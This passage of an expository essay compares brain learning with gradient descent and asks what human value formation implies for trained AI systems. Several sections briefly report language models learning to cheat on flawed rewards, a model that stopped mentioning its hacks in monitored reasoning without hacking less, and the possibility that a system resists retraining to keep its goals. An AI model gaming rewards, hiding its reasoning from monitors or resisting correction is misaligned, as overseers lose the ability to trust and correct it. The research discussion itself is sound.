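None of this rules out gradient descent, because any rule that moves a single expectation towards the outcome is a gradient step on some loss. *Cellular and subcellular specialization enables biology-constrained deep learning* (2025) argues more generally that successful learning must, by definition, have changed the brain in a direction that reduces error. But that direction need not be the steepest one, and many mechanisms could find it. The equation therefore gives only a formal analogy, as the Price equation did for evolution.

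### How backpropagation assigns credit

The Rescorla–Wagner rule covers one layer of connections, which run straight from the cues to the expectation. Most connections in a brain or a large network are further from the output, so it is harder to tell how much each contributed to a mistake. Engineers solve this credit assignment problem with backpropagation, which computes the slope for every weight by working backwards from the output.

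The small network described earlier multiplies its input by a and then by b. With an input of 1, a = 1 and b = 4, it outputs 4 when the right answer is 6, and its loss is (ab − 6)². The slope for b is 2(ab − 6)a, or −4. For a, the chain rule of calculus gives 2(ab − 6)b, or −16, so a should change four times as much as b. The correction to a depends on b, the next weight in the network. In a deeper network, the calculation includes every layer between a weight and the output.

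This is easy for a computer, which can look up b. *Local processors* (2026) gives two reasons why neuroscientists have doubted that a brain could do the same. Errors would have to travel back across layers, although a synapse has direct access only to the neurons it joins and the chemicals around it. They would also need return paths whose strengths kept matching those of the forward connections as these changed. A third objection, listed in *‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits* (2026), is that backpropagation has separate phases. The computer works out an answer and stores the activity of every unit before it sends the errors back, whereas neurons never pause to send errors back.

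### Ways round the objections

Feedback alignment is a proposal for learning without matching return paths, in which errors travel back through connections with fixed random strengths. In the small network, suppose the return path to a has strength −1 instead of 4, so that even its sign is wrong. At first a moves the wrong way, and with very small steps the answer falls from 4 to about −5. But once a is negative, b starts to fall and eventually becomes negative too, so the forward connection has adapted to match the sign of the return path. The network settles at a = −3.52 and b = −1.70, whose product is 6.

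Predictive coding deals with the problem of distance. Each layer of the network predicts the activity of the next, and separate neurons register any mismatch. During learning, the correct answer fixes the activity of the output neurons, while the neurons in between adjust theirs until the total mismatch is as small as possible. Each connection then changes in proportion to the activity at its sending end and the mismatch at its receiving end, both of which are available at the synapse.

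Song, Millidge and colleagues (2024) argue in *Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation* that prospective configuration is a different way of learning from backpropagation. In prospective configuration, the neurons first move to the pattern of activity that learning should produce, and the connections then change to make that pattern permanent, whereas in backpropagation the connections change first.

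Their example is a bear that sees a river and expects to hear water and smell salmon. One day it smells salmon but hears nothing, perhaps because of an ear injury. Suppose one middle neuron feeds both expectations, every connection has strength 1 and the learning rate is 0.1. With half the squared error as the loss, one step of backpropagation lowers the expected sound to 0.81. It also wrongly lowers the expected smell to 0.9, because both expectations depend on the connection into the middle neuron. Under prospective configuration, the middle neuron first settles at ⅔. The expected smell is then too weak, so the connection to smell grows while the others shrink. The expected sound falls to 0.92 and the expected smell only to 0.99. For the same reduction in expected sound, backpropagation lowers the expected smell more than three times as much.

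An experiment on human movement supports this account. People moved a stick towards a target while a force pushed it one way when the screen was blue and the other way when it was red. Later, a test trial combined the red screen with the push that had gone with blue. Afterwards, people compensated differently on blue screens, which the test trial had not shown. Song and colleagues could reproduce this with prospective configuration but not with backpropagation. In the backpropagation network, the input for blue was off during the test trial, so nothing that depended on it changed. In the prospective configuration network, the push that had gone with blue reactivated a middle neuron that stood for the blue situation, and its connections changed.

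The result shows that such a rule could produce the behaviour, but not that the brain uses it. Predictive coding also still needs matching forward and backward connections, though Song and colleagues argue that these could develop if synapses slowly decay and that effective credit assignment does not generally require them. The rival theories also partly overlap. If the neurons adjust for only a few steps before the connections change, predictive coding makes the same changes as backpropagation. The cortical model in *‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits* likewise behaves more like backpropagation when its learning signals are weak, and it learns continuously, without separate phases.

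### Individual signals in the cortex

Such error signals are hard to find in a living brain because nobody knows how much a particular neuron contributes to, say, playing the piano. In *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task*, Francioni, Tang and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by choosing how particular neurons would contribute to a task. They linked eight or ten neurons in a mouse's cortex to a striped pattern on a screen. Activity in half of the neurons turned the pattern towards an angle that earned sugar water, and activity in the other half turned it away. Six mice learned the task over two weeks.

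The team measured activity in each neuron's cell body and in its dendrite, a long branch that receives feedback from elsewhere in the brain. The helpful neurons' dendrites were more active, relative to their cell bodies, when the pattern was turning towards the target than when it was turning away. The unhelpful neurons showed the opposite. When the researchers suppressed the dendrites by switching on inhibitory cells, this difference disappeared and learning got worse.

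A single signal broadcast to every neuron would not have produced opposite effects in the two groups. Mark Harnett, who led the research, told MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences that learning from broadcast signals works but is inefficient, because all the neurons "basically get only one signal". Whitelam and colleagues' mutation procedure shows that a network can follow a gradient on average using one score for the whole network, so a brain with only broadcast signals could too. But tailored signals match backpropagation much more closely, because backpropagation gives every weight its own correction. Scheib, Newman and colleagues, working in a different laboratory, also found in *Distinct sensorimotor encoding in tuft dendrites and somata* that dendrites and cell bodies carry different information about actions and corrections.

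The match is still partial. In the mice, the dendrites tracked whether the error was growing or shrinking, while backpropagation uses the error itself. Francioni and colleagues say their results could also fit target propagation, in which each neuron receives a target for its activity instead of a slope. They do not know whether the dendritic signals change synapses or only guide the neurons' activity from moment to moment, or whether errors pass from one layer to the next.

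### Dopamine and prediction error

The best-known candidate for a broadcast error signal is dopamine, a chemical that certain neurons in the midbrain release. In temporal-difference learning, an algorithm that engineers also use, the error at each moment is

δ = r + V(next) − V(now)

where r is the reward at that moment and V the reward still expected. Suppose that a tone comes at an unpredictable time and juice worth 1 follows it. At first the error is 0 at the tone and 1 at the juice. After learning, the tone raises the expectation from 0 to 1, so the error is 1 at the tone and 0 at the juice. If the juice doesn't come, the error is −1.

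Midbrain dopamine neurons behave much like this. Their burst of activity moves from the reward to the cue, and their activity dips when an expected reward does not arrive. Sands, Batten and colleagues measured dopamine inside the noses of healthy people and found the same shift from reward to cue, both when the reward was a drink and when it was money (*Dynamics of dopamine transients in human olfactory epithelium during reward learning*, 2026).

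Even if dopamine carries exactly this error, the brain would not quite be using gradient descent, because each temporal-difference update treats V(next) as a fixed target, although V(next) is an estimate that further learning will change.

In some parts of the brain, dopamine also carries something narrower than the total error. In *Dopamine encodes deep network teaching signals for individual learning trajectories*, Liebana, Laffere and colleagues (2025) trained 40 mice to turn a wheel according to whether a picture appeared on the left or the right. Some mice learned about only one side. For instance, they turned one way if they saw a picture on the right and the other way if they did not. This worked just as well because every picture was on one side or the other, so a missing picture was as informative as a visible one. But dopamine in the dorsolateral striatum responded only to pictures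 on the side that the mouse used. Stimulating dopamine there after mistakes affected later choices only on that side, whereas extra water affected all choices.

The model that reproduced these results was a layered network with three prediction errors, one for its first layer and one for each of the two pathways in its second layer. Each set of connections follows the gradient of its own squared error. A model with a single error could match the animals' behaviour but not the effects of stimulating dopamine.

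*Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* (Burke, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) presents a more fundamental challenge. Mice heard a tone and then received sugar water, with a gap between trials of either one minute or ten. They needed 94 trials on average before they licked in anticipation when the gap was one minute, but 8.8 when it was ten. Both groups took about the same total time, so nine tenths of the first group's trials had in effect added nothing to their learning. The pattern held for gaps between 30 seconds and ten minutes, though with gaps of an hour the mice needed 3.6 trials instead of the predicted 1.3. Mice that had only six trials a day, one minute apart, learned as slowly per trial as mice that had fifty, so fatigue or a full stomach cannot explain the difference.

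Standard temporal-difference models could not reproduce this result. Burke and colleagues explain it with a model that looks backwards. At each reward, the brain updates its estimate of how often the tone came before a reward, P(tone | reward), and converts this into a prediction by Bayes' rule:

P(reward | tone) = P(tone | reward) × P(reward) / P(tone)

If the tone came before every reward but was twice as common as the rewards, the prediction is ½. Both parts of the calculation must cover the same stretch of the past, so when rewards are ten times rarer, each one has to count ten times as much. Burke's team tried making a temporal-difference model's learning rate grow with the gap between rewards in the same way. The model fitted better but still took too long to learn when the gaps were long.

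On this account, dopamine signals that a cue may have caused a reward, not that a prediction was wrong. The dispute is unresolved. Qian and colleagues found that unannounced rewards weaken what an animal has learned about a cue more than rewards that follow a different cue do, which they took as evidence for forward-looking predictions. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* (2026) replies that animals may treat two cues for the same reward as alike, which would protect what they have learned about the first. *Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning* (Hennig, Burrell and colleagues, 2026) reports that dopamine also affects an animal's response to a cue directly, so a change in licking need not reflect a change in what the animal has learned.

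### Do people learn in the same order as networks?

Behavioural tests compare the course of learning rather than its mechanism. *Human learning follows the dynamics of gradient descent* tested a surprising prediction, that people learning to sort things into categories would rely first on several weak clues that repeat each other, and only later on a stronger one. Suppose that three weak clues always agree and each has a correlation of 0.3 with the right answer, while an unrelated strong clue has a correlation of 0.6. The first gradient step from zero changes each weight in proportion to its correlation, so the weak clues together outweigh the strong one by 0.9 to 0.6. The network later corrects for the repetition, and the combined weight of the weak clues falls to 0.3. In the experiment, half of the participants also relied on the weak clues first, and people later shifted towards the strong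 one as the network did.

The largest comparison so far is *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks* (Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). In its first experiment, 207 people learned to sort eight cartoon bugs into good and bad. One feature, such as the wings, gave the right answer for six of the bugs but the wrong answer for the other two. Each person had a matching network, which saw the same 240 examples in the same order and took a gradient step after each. Both people and networks tended to learn the simple rule first, and for a while they did worse than chance on the exceptions. The order of the examples then affected how many had mastered both the rule and the exceptions at the final test:

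| Order of examples | People (%) | Networks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| exceptions introduced gradually | 65.3 | 51.4 |
| rule and exceptions mixed throughout | 44.4 | 41.3 |
| exceptions gradually withdrawn | 19.4 | 29.2 |

The networks learn the simple rule early because it explains most of the examples. The features that matter only for the exceptions then produce hardly any activity, so their slopes are small and the network is slow to recover them. If this is why a gradual introduction helps, it should help more when a learner is already used to ignoring features. In a second experiment, 1,027 people first practised either a one-feature or a two-feature rule. Both people and networks gained more from the gradual order on the exceptions after practising the one-feature rule. The type of practice made no difference in networks whose middle layer could not change.

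Rubruck and colleagues chose the networks' learning rate and noise to match people's average accuracy in the first experiment, so part of that resemblance is built in. The second experiment is better evidence, because they kept those settings and refitted only the rate of random answers. People and networks still differed in the first experiment, where the gradual order also improved people's accuracy on ordinary bugs but slightly reduced the networks'. The researchers could not check people's brains for the shrunken activity found in the networks, so they relied on reaction times instead. They also state that biological systems do not learn by gradient descent.

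Layered networks also learn in stages, with long pauses. In the small network, progress is slow while both connections are weak, because strengthening either does little until the other is stronger. The slope for a is −16 when a = 1 and b = 4, but only −0.12 when both are 0.01. Liebana and colleagues found similar pauses in their mice, whose accuracy stayed near 50% before it rose. An early preference for left or right also predicted which strategy a mouse would use weeks later. Their layered model reproduced both patterns, but a single-layer version did not.

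A model can resemble learners' brain activity without having been trained as they were. In *Predictive and feedback signals differently shape the formation of language representations*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) taught 102 adults an artificial language for seven days by telling them whether their answers were right. They compared brain scans from the first day with small language models. A model trained only to predict the next word best matched the patterns that learners shared. A model trained on feedback was better for predicting which individuals would do well on the last day. Yang's team stresses that finding such a match does not require assuming that people share the models' learning algorithm.

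### Three levels, three verdicts

The evidence supports different verdicts for the equation, the synapse and the course of learning.

| Level | Conclusion | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| equation | a cue gains nothing when others already predict the outcome | purely formal |
| synapse | neurons learn from feedback that depends on their own contribution | provisionally causal |
| synapse | connections change as backpropagation would change them | neither, on present evidence |
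| course of learning | simple rules come first, and learners are slow to recover features they have come to ignore | provisionally causal |

Blocking is a real effect in animals, so the first verdict may seem harsh. But the conclusion depends on an equation, and Burke's results show how far real learning can depart from the usual version of that equation.

Whether the brain and gradient descent share a cause at the synapse depends on how precisely the conclusion describes that cause. If the conclusion is only that tailored feedback makes learning possible, it does not matter that a computer calculates a correction while a dendrite receives one through chemistry. Suppressing the dendrites in the mice removed the tailored signals and disrupted learning, which is the kind of evidence Hesse's second requirement calls for. If the conclusion is about side effects, exactly which connections change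 matters more. The bear's sense of smell would suffer much less under prospective configuration than under backpropagation, and Song and colleagues report that networks trained by backpropagation also lose more of an old task when they learn a new one. People's ability to learn new things without forgetting old ones is therefore a poor reason to expect the same of an AI model.

The third level has some causal support because changing the supposed cause, earlier practice, changed learning in the predicted direction in both people and networks. The likely common cause is that both correct errors through several layers, whatever rule they use. Many rules would produce similar curves, so the curves cannot show that the brain uses gradient descent.

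To show that the analogy is material for backpropagation itself, researchers would have to measure synapses as well as activity. An experiment like the one with the striped pattern could record the strength of individual synapses in at least two successive layers before and after learning. If each synapse changed in proportion to its input and to its neuron's own error signal, and if artificially reversing that signal reversed the change, the brain and the network would share a cause at the level of single connections. The experiment would also need a case like the bear's, in which one expectation fails and another is correct, because backpropagation does not change the connection to the correct expectation, while prospective configuration strengthens it.

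## What does human learning suggest about the values a trained system will acquire?

Babies enjoy warmth and food and dislike pain. They grow into adults who may care about honesty, a football club or the welfare of strangers, and hardly any of them care mainly about the reward signals in their own brains. Proponents of the argument from human learning compare those signals with the reward in AI training. They infer that a trained system, like a person, may come to value something other than its reward.

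A system that wanted only reward would have a motive to seize whatever delivers it. If the system wanted something else, it would lack that motive but might not want what its developers intended.

### Shards

Alex Turner and Quintin Pope gave the argument its best-known form, shard theory. AXRP (2023), a podcast that interviewed Pope, describes the theory as focusing on what AI training has in common with human learning within a lifetime. A shard is a learned influence on decisions that becomes active in particular situations. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, gives the example of a person whose brain produces a reward when a friend smiles. The reward strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as the decision to meet the friend or tell a joke. After many smiles the person has a friendship shard, which favours plans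 that involve friends. The value concerns friends because the person was thinking about the friend, not about reward, when the reward came.

The same could happen to a robot that gets a reward each time it puts rubbish in a bin. The robot is processing information about rubbish and bins when the reward arrives, so the update makes it more inclined to look for both. If the robot later learns about the button that delivers the reward, it has no established motive to press the button, and doing so would take time away from tidying.

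A robot that aimed for clean floors would get as much reward as one that aimed for reward itself, and the same was true of the networks that sought doors and red things. So even if training favours whatever gets the most reward, as one objection holds, it need not favour the robot that aims for reward.

The conclusion that a system can come to value what accompanied its reward is provisionally causal under the five-step test. Anyone who has trained a dog with treats can recognise the likeness, and reward strengthens the processes that led to it in both human learning and AI training. The agent that ignored the coin also showed that reward can produce an unintended goal in a machine.

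Shard theory may overstate how much learning depends on specific situations. ErisApprentice (2024), in *Shard Theory*, finds the theory's emphasis on context similar to conditioning, but objects that it leaves out top-down influences, which can make learning less tied to particular situations. For example, someone who becomes a vegetarian after reading a book may lose interest in dozens of dishes at once, without having had a bad experience with any of them.

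### A teacher inside the brain

Steven Byrnes agrees that people learn their values from innate rewards, but pays much more attention to what those rewards are. He divides the brain into two parts, as an essay in the magazine Asterisk explains. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, starts with little useful knowledge and learns throughout life. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is largely innate and supplies the signals that train the learning subsystem. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes treats the steering subsystem's innate drives as roughly equivalent to the reward function in reinforcement learning, the rule that determines how much reward each event brings.

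The steering subsystem has to respond to things that genes could not have anticipated. A researcher who makes a mistake in front of an admired scientist feels ashamed, though no gene contains the concept of a scientist. Byrnes proposes that circuits he calls Thought Assessors learn to predict, from whatever the learner is thinking, how the steering subsystem will react. In one of his examples, a baby laughs when it senses a little danger but is basically safe, as in tickling. The corresponding Thought Assessor gradually learns which more abstract situations also combine slight danger with safety, and eventually, as an adult, the person laughs at an awkward remark.

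Some of the evidence fits the theory. Asterisk reports that a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, as one would expect if detailed instructions had evolved there. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neurons, which suggests many separate training signals. But neither finding shows that Thought Assessors exist, and the essay calls the theory "far from validated in its details".

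### Why most people refuse heroin

Heroin would be highly rewarding, yet most people never try it. According to some mathematical theorems, a reinforcement learner will end up with the behaviour that earns the most reward if it tries every action often enough, which people don't do.

Suppose that refusing heroin brings a reward of 1, accepting it brings 100, and a person accepts one offer in a million. Over a thousand offers, the chance of ever accepting is about 0.1%, so the reward of 100 will almost certainly never affect the person. But a single dose could make accepting again much more likely. One standard learning rule changes the logarithm of the odds of repeating an action in proportion to the difference between its reward and the usual one. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first dose raises the log odds of accepting by 0.1 × (100 − 1), or 9.9, which takes the chance of accepting from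 one in a million to about 2%. A second dose takes it above 99%.

People also refuse heroin because they can foresee how it would change them. A father who loves his children and knows heroin's effects expects that he would come to neglect them if he took it, and his love for them gives him a reason to refuse. This is what shard theorists mean when they say that values resist replacement. The resistance depends on knowing what the drug does, so parents keep drugs away from small children instead of relying on the children's values.

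The resistance works mainly before the reward has created a desire. Holton and Berridge (2014), in *Addiction between compulsion and choice*, describe addicts who go on taking a drug although they know they will lose family, friends and most of what makes life worth living. They may not like the drug, and many relapse long after withdrawal is over. So a reward can create a desire that conflicts with the person's other values and that those values cannot remove.

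For a language model, the nearest counterpart of heroin is a scoring flaw that gives a high reward for cheating. The model is first trained on text, which determines how likely it is to cheat when reinforcement learning begins. Reinforcement learning then scores a huge number of its answers. If the model cheats in one answer out of 10,000 and training scores a million answers, it would cheat about 100 times even if the rewards had no effect, and in practice each success makes the next more likely. A low initial chance of finding the reward therefore protects a model much less than it protects a person.

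Foresight could still help, since a model that recognised a loophole and objected to cheating might avoid it, as the father avoids heroin. But the models in the UK AI Security Institute's experiments usually learned to cheat despite instructions not to, so any objections they had picked up from text were too weak to stop them.

Training on text also undermines part of the original argument. The tidying robot did not reason about reward, so training had no such reasoning to strengthen. But a language model is trained on text about scores, graders and rewards before reinforcement learning begins. It can therefore reason about what the grader will reward, and reward can strengthen that habit. One of shard theory's proponents conceded this in 2025, but said experiments were needed to find out how often it happens.

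It is good for a system's values to resist replacement only if the values are good. A system that foresaw how further training would change its values might try to prevent the training, which would also stop people from correcting it. People are often relaxed about changes in their own values, and expect to care about different things at 50 than at 20. Byrnes attributes this to their wish to have whatever desires the people they admire would approve of. A machine without that wish would have a straightforward reason to keep its goals, because keeping them makes it more likely to achieve them. For example, it is more likely to cure a disease next year if it still wants to then.

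### How approval becomes kindness

A girl shares her lunch with a friend and enjoys the friend being pleased with her. In *Social drives 2*, Byrnes calls this approval reward, an innate response to other people's feelings about oneself. Just imagining their reaction produces a weaker version, which he identifies with pride. He guesses that people may seek it thousands of times a day. The girl can therefore feel proud of a kindness nobody saw or uneasy about a theft nobody will discover.

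Estrada, writing for the University of California, Santa Barbara, quotes the psychologist Daniel Sznycer, who similarly calls pride "an internal reward" that draws people towards acts others value. *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* argues that approval and disapproval have worked as reward and punishment since early in human history, and so helped norms spread.

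Approval makes people want whatever their friends and idols admire, which may be honesty, ruthlessness or a style of clothing, so it does not always teach kindness. It also has little effect when a person is dealing with an enemy or somebody who seems unimportant. In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes distinguishes approval from sympathy reward, in which another person's happiness or distress feels good or bad in itself. A child with both has a reason to be kind even to people whose approval the child doesn't care about.

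The neurons that Byrnes's account requires are so far hypothetical. One reader objected that if approval reward can explain why someone saves up for a car, it can explain almost anything. The objection has some merit, because nearly every plan would impress somebody. The theory would be easier to test if it predicted how people behave when a particular brain circuit is weak.

In *Value Internalization*, Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024) simulated one way a behavior could persist after the people who approved of it have left. They trained agents to reach a green square on a small grid. Each step forward carried a penalty of 0.045, and a simulated caregiver gave a reward of 0.4 at the square. When the caregiver left after 6,000 rounds, an ordinary agent soon stopped going to the square, because walking now brought only penalties. A second agent, which had learned to predict the caregiver's rewards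 and gave them to itself, kept reaching the square as reliably as if the caregiver had stayed.

In a second version, the caregiver rewarded the agent when another player reached the square, which required the agent to move a boulder out of that player's way. The agent with internal rewards kept helping after the caregiver left. But in the original task, when the researchers trained the internal model on only a twelfth of the data, the agent learned to walk in loops that the model scored highly. Its internal reward rose while it reached the square less often.

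Rewarding the agent as soon as it moves the boulder, which they point out might seem more natural, would teach it to value moving boulders instead of helping. Parents who praise a child for saying sorry run a similar risk.

A language model first learns from text how kind people write and how others respond to them. Then people, or another model trained on their judgements, give higher scores to considerate answers. This could strengthen a concern for the user, or a habit of sounding considerate to whoever gives the score. The reward usually depends only on the answer, so the same answer gets the same score whichever of the two produced it.

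Rong and Kleiman-Weiner compare their internal model to the reward model that scores answers when developers train a language model on human feedback. However, a person keeps the internal model for life, whereas the reward model is normally separate from the language model. The simulated agent lost its good behaviour only because it kept learning. A released language model's weights no longer change, so it doesn't need the reward model to keep behaving considerately.

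### What people and language models share

The table sorts the main properties by what people knew in late 2026. The last two rows are the conclusions from the heroin and kindness cases.

| Property | Person | Language model | Part of the analogy |
|---|---|---|---|
| learning from prediction and reward | both at once, throughout life | mostly prediction first, then reward | positive |
| largely untrained starting connections | probably true of the cortex, but not of the steering subsystem | true before training on text, but not before reinforcement | mixed |
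| innate social drives | approval, sympathy and others | none; developers choose the rewards | negative |
| a body | hunger, pain, fatigue | none | negative |
| continual learning | never stops | weights usually stay fixed after release | negative |
| quantity of data | perhaps 200 million words by the age of 20 | trillions of words | negative |
| dependence on other people | needs their care and goodwill | needs them for data, rewards and electricity | neutral |
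| imitation of human text | imitates selected people, partly through language | learns to predict every kind of writer | neutral |
| values that resist replacement | often, if the person foresees the change | unsettled | neutral |
| kindness when nobody is watching | common | unsettled | neutral |

The difference in data between a model and a child matters more than the model's lack of a body. Hunger explains why people value food, but not why they keep promises. A model learns what honesty, addiction and flattery are before it gets any reward, whereas a child learns such concepts while being rewarded.

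Dependence on others is a neutral analogy because it could affect people and models differently. People who need their neighbours have a reason to want to be liked, and they also have drives that make being liked pleasant. A model needs people too, but nobody has shown that this makes it value their goodwill.

Imitation is neutral because text records what people did and said, but only indirectly why. A model learns to predict the words of both swindlers and honest people, and in predicting an honest person's words it may acquire something like the motive behind them, or only learn to sound like that person.

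### How much do innate drives matter?

Optimists emphasize how little genes specify about human values. No innate circuit contains the concept of a friend, yet nearly everyone comes to care about friends. If crude rewards and a general learner can produce this so reliably, optimists argue, developers should be able to do at least as well when they choose the rewards and the model already has the concepts. One supporter of shard theory adds that people acquire most of their values through language, in a way that resembles predicting text, with innate drives only as a foundation.

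Pessimists reply that almost everyone has the same foundation, so comparing ordinary people can't reveal how much depends on it. Byrnes points to sociopaths, who on his account feel little or no approval reward, although they grow up in the same societies as everyone else and know the same norms. Many can describe kindness well and still treat other people as tools. If he is right about the cause, learning and culture are not enough. He presents this as a simple theory that he likes, and sociopaths may differ from other people in several ways, so the evidence is suggestive at best, but it bears directly on what optimists assume.

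The disagreement looks different for language models, because they learn from people who have these drives. Byrnes accepts that such models already behave to some extent as if they had approval reward. He takes no position on whether much more capable models would still do so, because he expects general intelligence to come from more brain-like systems, whose rewards would include approval only if programmers added it. Many researchers expect language models to be enough for general intelligence. Asterisk grants that if they are right, Byrnes's picture has little relevance to AI safety. This concedes too much, since developers now also train language models by reinforcement, and somebody has to choose the rewards.

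The inference from human kindness to a kind AI fails the five-step test for a system that learns only from reward and has no counterpart of the social drives, because those drives seem to be an essential cause of kindness in people. Imitation might make a language model kind instead, but that would be a different cause, so the evidence for it has to come from language models.

### Choosing a reward

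Developers might try to avoid the problem by having an AI learn what people value and then promote it. In *AI Alignment and Human Reward* (2021), the philosopher Patrick Butlin asks which human values the AI should promote. He considers innate reward functions as a target, because they describe people's most fundamental values, from which people learn the rest. For example, people find food, sex and some social contact innately rewarding, but come to value ice cream, books and particular friendships only through experience.

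A life rich in innate reward might be a good one. It would include plenty of food, little injury and, if social rewards require real relationships, friends and family. Psychologists argue that people find learning and exploration motivating in themselves, and some AI researchers explain this partly by treating progress in learning as a reward. If they are right, a life rich in innate reward would also include knowledge and skill.

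Butlin is less optimistic about using reward as a precise target. The brain generates its own reward signals, so an AI could give somebody a high-reward life by stimulating the brain directly. The heroin case illustrates this problem, since an AI that served only a person's reward function might offer the drug even though the person's learned values reject it. If pleasure is reward, a convincing simulation would also provide a high-reward life. People may also have several reward functions, or none.

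More recent work concerns the reward that developers give the AI. The reinforcement-learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton expect future agents to learn from their own experience, with rewards based on signals from the world. Byrnes replies in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* that Silver and Sutton have no adequate plan for making such agents safe. For example, a penalty for lying in practice punishes only the lies that somebody detects, so a capable agent could learn to avoid detection.

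In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes calls rewards that depend only on outward conduct "behaviorist" and says that human social drives also depend on a person's thoughts, which is why an undetected lie can still feel bad. Curiosity rewards are among the few textbook examples of non-behaviorist rewards in AI.

Copying that feature would be risky. In the small run that Google analysed for its Gemini 4 report, the score depended partly on the model's written reasoning, and over time the model mentioned fewer of its hacks but did not hack less. People may show a milder form of the same effect. Byrnes argues that approval reward skews people's self-image towards whatever their friends and idols admire. Rewarding thoughts can improve the motive or only the description of it, and Byrnes does not yet know how to ensure that it improves the motive.

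Experiments on how trained behaviour generalises give shard theory some support. The models trained on poisonous fish recipes gave bad answers mainly when a question related to the sea, much as a shard becomes active only in certain situations. But any learner that fits its data closely could show this pattern. Jose and Stastny's experiments are a further reason for caution, because the values their models stated did not determine what the models learned next.

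*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* questions whether an AI needs human-like motives. It grants that strange motives make behaviour in new situations harder to predict, but argues that if current models have a mix of alien drives and still mostly behave well in unfamiliar situations, such drives may generalise safely enough. This argument is reasonable for situations similar to those that people can already check. Human-like motives would not guarantee good behaviour in other situations either. Powerful people, for example, often surround themselves with flatterers, and the desire for approval then restrains them less.

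## Should gradient descent be matched with evolution or with a lifetime of learning?

Natural selection shaped the human genome over millions of years, and each person then learns for decades. An AI model also develops in stages. Developers choose a design, gradient descent sets the weights, and the finished model adapts to the text a user gives it, which researchers call in-context learning. For example, if a prompt gives three nouns in an invented language with their plurals, a model can often work out the plural of a fourth. Its weights do not change, so it does not retain what it learned after the conversation ends.

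The evolution analogy and the human-learning analogy both try to explain the middle stage, gradient descent, and they lead to different expectations about it.

### The rival pairings

Buckman's *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution* matches gradient descent with evolution and in-context learning with human learning. This removes four puzzles that come from comparing training with human learning. Training ends before people use the model, whereas a person never stops learning. It takes far more text than anybody could read. Teaching a model a new skill takes many examples or trials, though people can often learn one from an explanation. And training on one skill can suddenly ruin another, while human skills fade slowly. Like training, evolution is slow, draws on a vast amount of experience and can lose old traits, whereas in-context learning is quick and needs only a few examples.

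Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, matches gradient descent with learning over a lifetime. Evolution then corresponds to the developers' search for a good architecture and settings, such as the learning rate. CuriousApe11 (2023), in *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent*, gives a reason for this pairing. Natural selection produced the brain's layout and its rules for changing connections, and gradient descent is such a rule, which developers choose before training starts.

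Others distinguish pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text, from the reinforcement learning that follows. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, in a text that MarketNews reproduces, calls pretraining "our crappy evolution". He argues that nobody will rerun evolution, so text from the internet has to provide the starting point for reinforcement learning, although animals learn almost nothing this way. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, told the Dwarkesh Podcast that treating reinforcement learning as different from pretraining is a red herring. According to *On Dwarkesh Patel’s 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, he places in-context learning between people's short-term and long-term learning.

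| Proposal | Architecture and settings | Pretraining | Reinforcement learning | In-context learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buckman | – | evolution | evolution | a lifetime |
| Pope | evolution | a lifetime | a lifetime | – |
| Karpathy | – | evolution | a lifetime, roughly | – |
| Amodei | – | same match as reinforcement learning | same match as pretraining | between short-term and long-term learning |

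Perhaps no pairing will fit every stage of training. *The Man Who Summoned Ghosts* quotes Karpathy's suggestion that language models, which he calls ghosts, may be to animals what planes are to birds.

### Which predictions change

| Question | Training as evolution | Training as a lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| What is a newly released model like? | a newborn with its learning still ahead | an adult who can no longer form lasting memories |
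| Why does it need so much text? | the text stands in for the experience of its ancestors | it learns less efficiently than a child |
| How could its motives go wrong after release? | inherited drives meet new options, as with contraception | habits from one place fail in another, as when an adult emigrates |
| Could its abilities leap? | yes, if models began to keep what they learn from prompts | only through some other cause, such as AI doing AI research |

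The row on text has consequences for research. If training is like a lifetime of learning, researchers should look for a better learning rule that could close the gap in data between a model and a child. If it is like evolution, there may be little gap to close, because a child also benefits from what natural selection has already built into the brain.

The choice of pairing also affects forecasts. In Pope's view, humans became capable in so many fields because science and culture kept adding to what each generation could learn from, rather than because of a small change to the brain. An AI system would likewise need new data in each field, so he expects it to gain abilities in fewer fields at once than the evolution analogy suggests. He also sees no large amount of wasted computation that AI could start to use, as humans did through culture. OpenAI predicted some aspects of GPT-4's performance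 from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less computation, and Pope doubts that all the company's tuning runs together used as much as the final training run.

Some predictions are the same under every pairing. Steven Byrnes, replying to CuriousApe11, says that a system trained on a reward need not have the goal of maximising it, or even know what it is. He thinks evolution illustrates this perfectly well, as would other examples.

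A discussion titled *one very crucial advantage we have over evolution is that our goals* distinguishes two gaps that such a system can have. What people value can differ from what would bring them the most reward, and from what would maximise their genetic fitness. What an AI system values can differ from what scores well in training, and from what its creators intended. The robot that puts rubbish in bins might care about filling bins rather than about its reward, while its owner wanted a clean floor. One participant expects AI systems' values to be much closer to their creators' intentions than human values are to genetic fitness. Neither pairing guarantees this, since an owner can reward the wrong thing.

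### Is a lifetime the closer source?

On his website, TurnTrout, Alex Turner gives the main argument for matching gradient descent with a lifetime of learning. Brains and AI models both learn through many small local changes, driven by prediction and reward. They also differ in many ways, but Turner thinks evolution differs from training even more in nearly all of them.

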